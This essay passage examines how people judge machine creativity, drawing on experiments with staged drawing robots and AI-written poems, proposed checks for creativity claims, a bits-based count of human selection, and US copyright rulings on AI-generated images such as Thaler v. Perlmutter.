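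A programmer can give software some way to assess its own work, or merely make it look as if it does. Colton and colleagues call the latter "computational creativity theatre". In *From Product to Producer*, Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues describe portrait software that shows a human hand appearing to paint the picture. They also mention AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, in which a person placed the program's stones on a real board. The hand may mislead people about how the portrait software works, but having a person place the stones didn't affect the quality of AlphaGo's moves.

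### What observers respond to

Pennanen and colleagues measured the effect of such staging in an experiment with 60 people, mostly from two Finnish universities. They told participants that robots had made a set of still-life drawings on their own, and asked for creativity ratings from 0 to 100. Participants first saw only the finished drawings, then watched videos, filmed through a glass table, in which lines appeared but the robot stayed hidden. Finally, they watched the robots draw in the same room.

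| What people saw | Average creativity rating |
|---|---|
| The drawing | 48.3 |
| The drawing and a video of the lines appearing | 52.8 |
| The drawing and the robot at work | 58.5 |

The total increase is about half the standard deviation of the ratings. The researchers call this a large effect (partial eta squared of 0.18). It made no significant difference whether the robot was a plain plotter or a shiny white arm.

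A human artist had made all the drawings, and the robots were copying them from a script. A camera pointed at the plant and the toy animal only to make the story believable. Some people believed the arm was thinking when it paused between commands. They may have been right that the drawings showed some creativity, but they credited it to the robots instead of the artist.

Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the ratings might have risen because people got used to the task. The researchers chose this order because people who had seen a robot could no longer judge a drawing on its own.

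Labels can also lower ratings. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 696 people to rate poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT 3.5. People led to expect AI poems gave lower ratings than people who expected human ones. Yet when 1,634 other people tried to tell which poems were which, they were right only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. This suggests that the lower ratings were a response to the label rather than to the poems.

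Labels don't always determine how people judge a work. In 2011 Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner showed students pairs of abstract paintings, one by a professional artist and the other by a child or an animal. The students tended to judge the professional's painting better even when the researchers had swapped the labels. So people can project onto a work and still notice real qualities in it.

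People answer differently when asked whether an AI's work is art and whether the AI is an artist. In two experiments with 693 people, Elzė Sigutė Mikalonytė and Markus Kneer found in 2022 that people accepted paintings by robots as art about as readily as paintings by humans, but were much less willing to call the robot an artist. In a survey summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people credited humans with more agency and creativity than artificial systems, and those who saw more agency also tended to see more creativity. This fits the view that calling someone creative gives them credit, but a correlation can't show which judgement comes first.

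A machine can even benefit from being open about what it is. In *Not Human, Funnier* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 32 people compared two AI comedians and found the one that joked about being a machine funnier than an ordinary GPT comedian. But the two told different jokes, so the study can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the material.

None of these comparisons separates dislike of machines from dislike of chance. To do that, researchers could show two groups the same computer-generated picture, telling one that the program picked it at random from thousands and the other that the program compared thousands and kept the best. If the first group gave lower ratings, Colton would be right that people care how the dots got there.

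### Four ways to check

People both overrate and underrate machines, so their reactions alone can't settle whether a machine has some ability. Suppose a spectator in the theatre calls the chatbot witty. If that word describes the chatbot, it should help predict lines the chatbot hasn't written yet. Researchers could give the chatbot 40 new scenes and show its replies to readers as plain text, without actors' help. If the chatbot's fans predict that readers will laugh at 20 of the replies and sceptics predict 4, then 18 laughs would favour the fans.

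The claim should also hold up once we know how the system works. An explanation counts against the claim only if it removes the reason for making it, not just the sense of wonder. The claim that the drawing robots interpret the plant fails this test, because they follow a script. Learning that a model drew its words at random from a list of probabilities is not enough to stop calling a good poem creative, since nobody liked the poem for the draws. Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory undermines the idea that an image model meant to give a pair of trousers three legs, but the picture is still new relative to the training data.

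A third check is to replace the model's lines with random words and keep everything else the same, including the actors and the operator. If the audience laughs just as much, the laughter was not evidence about the model. But this is a weak test, because any grammatical sentence has an advantage over random words. A stricter test is to use a line that the chatbot wrote for a different scene.

Suppose that spectators laugh at these numbers of lines out of 20:

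| Source of the lines | Lines that get a laugh |
|---|---|
| Random words | 3 |
| The chatbot, writing for another scene | 10 |
| The chatbot, writing for this scene | 12 |

The actors can get three laughs out of anything. Fluent sentences add seven, and responding to the scene adds only two. Someone who saw only the last version might attribute all twelve laughs to the chatbot's quick reactions.

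Finally, the claim should not depend on a person choosing among the machine's outputs. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020) reports that people could tell AI poems from human ones unless a person had picked the AI poems. The result with picked poems therefore reflected the person's choices as much as the model's ability. Porter and Machery used the first poems that ChatGPT returned, and people still couldn't tell them from human ones. The two studies used different poems and readers, but human selection no longer seems necessary for the newer model's poems to pass as human. Passing as human is not the same as being creative. If an agent compares its own drafts and keeps the best, that selection counts as part of the system.

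These checks work only when the claim is clear. The musician's remark that the improved ReaLchords "was listening" could mean that the system fits its chords to what its partner plays. That claim passes all four checks. It predicts that the system will follow a change of key, and the musicians found that it did. Random chords would not follow the change, nobody picked the chords for the system, and the claim still holds once we know how the system was trained. If "listening" means that the system experiences the music, none of the four checks can test the claim.

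### Picking one poem out of a hundred

When a person does the selecting, counting yes-or-no choices, or bits, shows how much selecting they did. Choosing one of 100 poems supplies at most

$$\log_2 100\approx 6.6\text{ bits}$$

The figure is lower if the choice is easy to predict. Someone who takes the first poem 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks evenly from the other 99, supplies about 1.1 bits. Someone who writes a 14-word line, with ten equally likely words to choose from at each step, supplies about 47 bits.

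An operator who picks one of four lines for the Cyborg supplies at most 2 bits each time, so 30 picks in an evening supply up to 60 bits. That is far more than the person with the poems supplies, though each poem may have taken longer to read.

The number of bits doesn't show who deserves credit for the result. Picking the worst of the 100 poems supplies as many bits as picking the best. An editor who spots a fine poem that everyone else overlooked deserves more credit than one who picks the obvious winner, but both supply at most 6.6 bits. The count also doesn't measure how good the 100 poems were to begin with.

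In 2022, Jason Allen won a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made in Midjourney, an image generator, which brought this question to a wide public. Allen said the picture took at least 624 prompts. Picking one of 624 pictures supplies at most 9.3 bits of information, but Allen also reworded the prompts as he went, which may have contributed far more.

*The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* uses the prize to ask whether the person who wrote the prompts was the picture's creative origin. It argues that the usual concept of creativity mixes institutional, scientific and existential purposes. Who should get a prize or a copyright is an institutional question and what a system can do is a scientific one, so they may need different answers.

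### Control, chance and copyright

The US Copyright Office refused to register Allen's picture in 2023 because he would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated. Its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, took the general position that, with the technology then available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

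LexBlog explains that the U.S. Copyright Office took the widely different results one prompt can give as a sign that the user lacks control. The National Law Review quotes the Office's view that a user who keeps revising a prompt is "re-rolling" the dice. Revising gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. By this reasoning, someone who asks for 100 poems and keeps one is not the author of that poem.

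The US Copyright Office tested a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the system chose the cat's size, pose and expression, put clothes under the robe and added a human hand that didn't belong there. The Office also rejected the argument that many rounds of prompting should count toward copyright. The Supreme Court had already held in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

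A user can still get copyright protection by contributing more than a prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the example of a user whose own work remains visible in the output.

Artists can object that Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land, yet he was clearly the author of his paintings. The Copyright Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the texture and the place of each addition, and carried out these choices with his own body. On this view, authorship depends on how much control a person has rather than on whether they can predict the result.

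That is a good answer, but it weakens the argument from varying results. With a fixed seed, the prompt normally returns the same cat every time, and the user still hasn't chosen the cat's expression. So the details the system filled in are better evidence for the Office's conclusion than the variation is.

The result of a revision probably isn't always a matter of chance, either. If a user asks for a grey cat instead of a black one, and the system reliably changes only the colour, the user has controlled the colour. How much control users have depends on how well the system follows instructions, and the Office accepted that its conclusion could change if future tools gave users more control.

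### Thaler's machines in court

Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his Creativity Machine as its only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This left the ruling in place, but it does not mean that the justices endorsed it.

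The ruling is narrow. Thaler also wanted to argue that he was the author because he had built the machine, but Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports that he had waived that argument, so the court did not decide it. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* says people can still copyright works they make with AI if they name a person as the author. The judges did not have to find out how the Creativity Machine made the picture, what its noise contributed, or whether the picture was any good.

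Thaler's patent applications for DABUS show that legal status doesn't settle whether a system is creative, because countries reached different decisions about the same machine. In 2021 South Africa, whose patent office does not check whether an invention is new, granted a patent that names DABUS as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor has to be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion for British patents in 2023.

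Copyright is also a poor measure of creativity. American law requires only a small amount of creativity, but it must come from a person. The law therefore protects a dull holiday snapshot but would not protect a brilliant picture made by a machine working alone.
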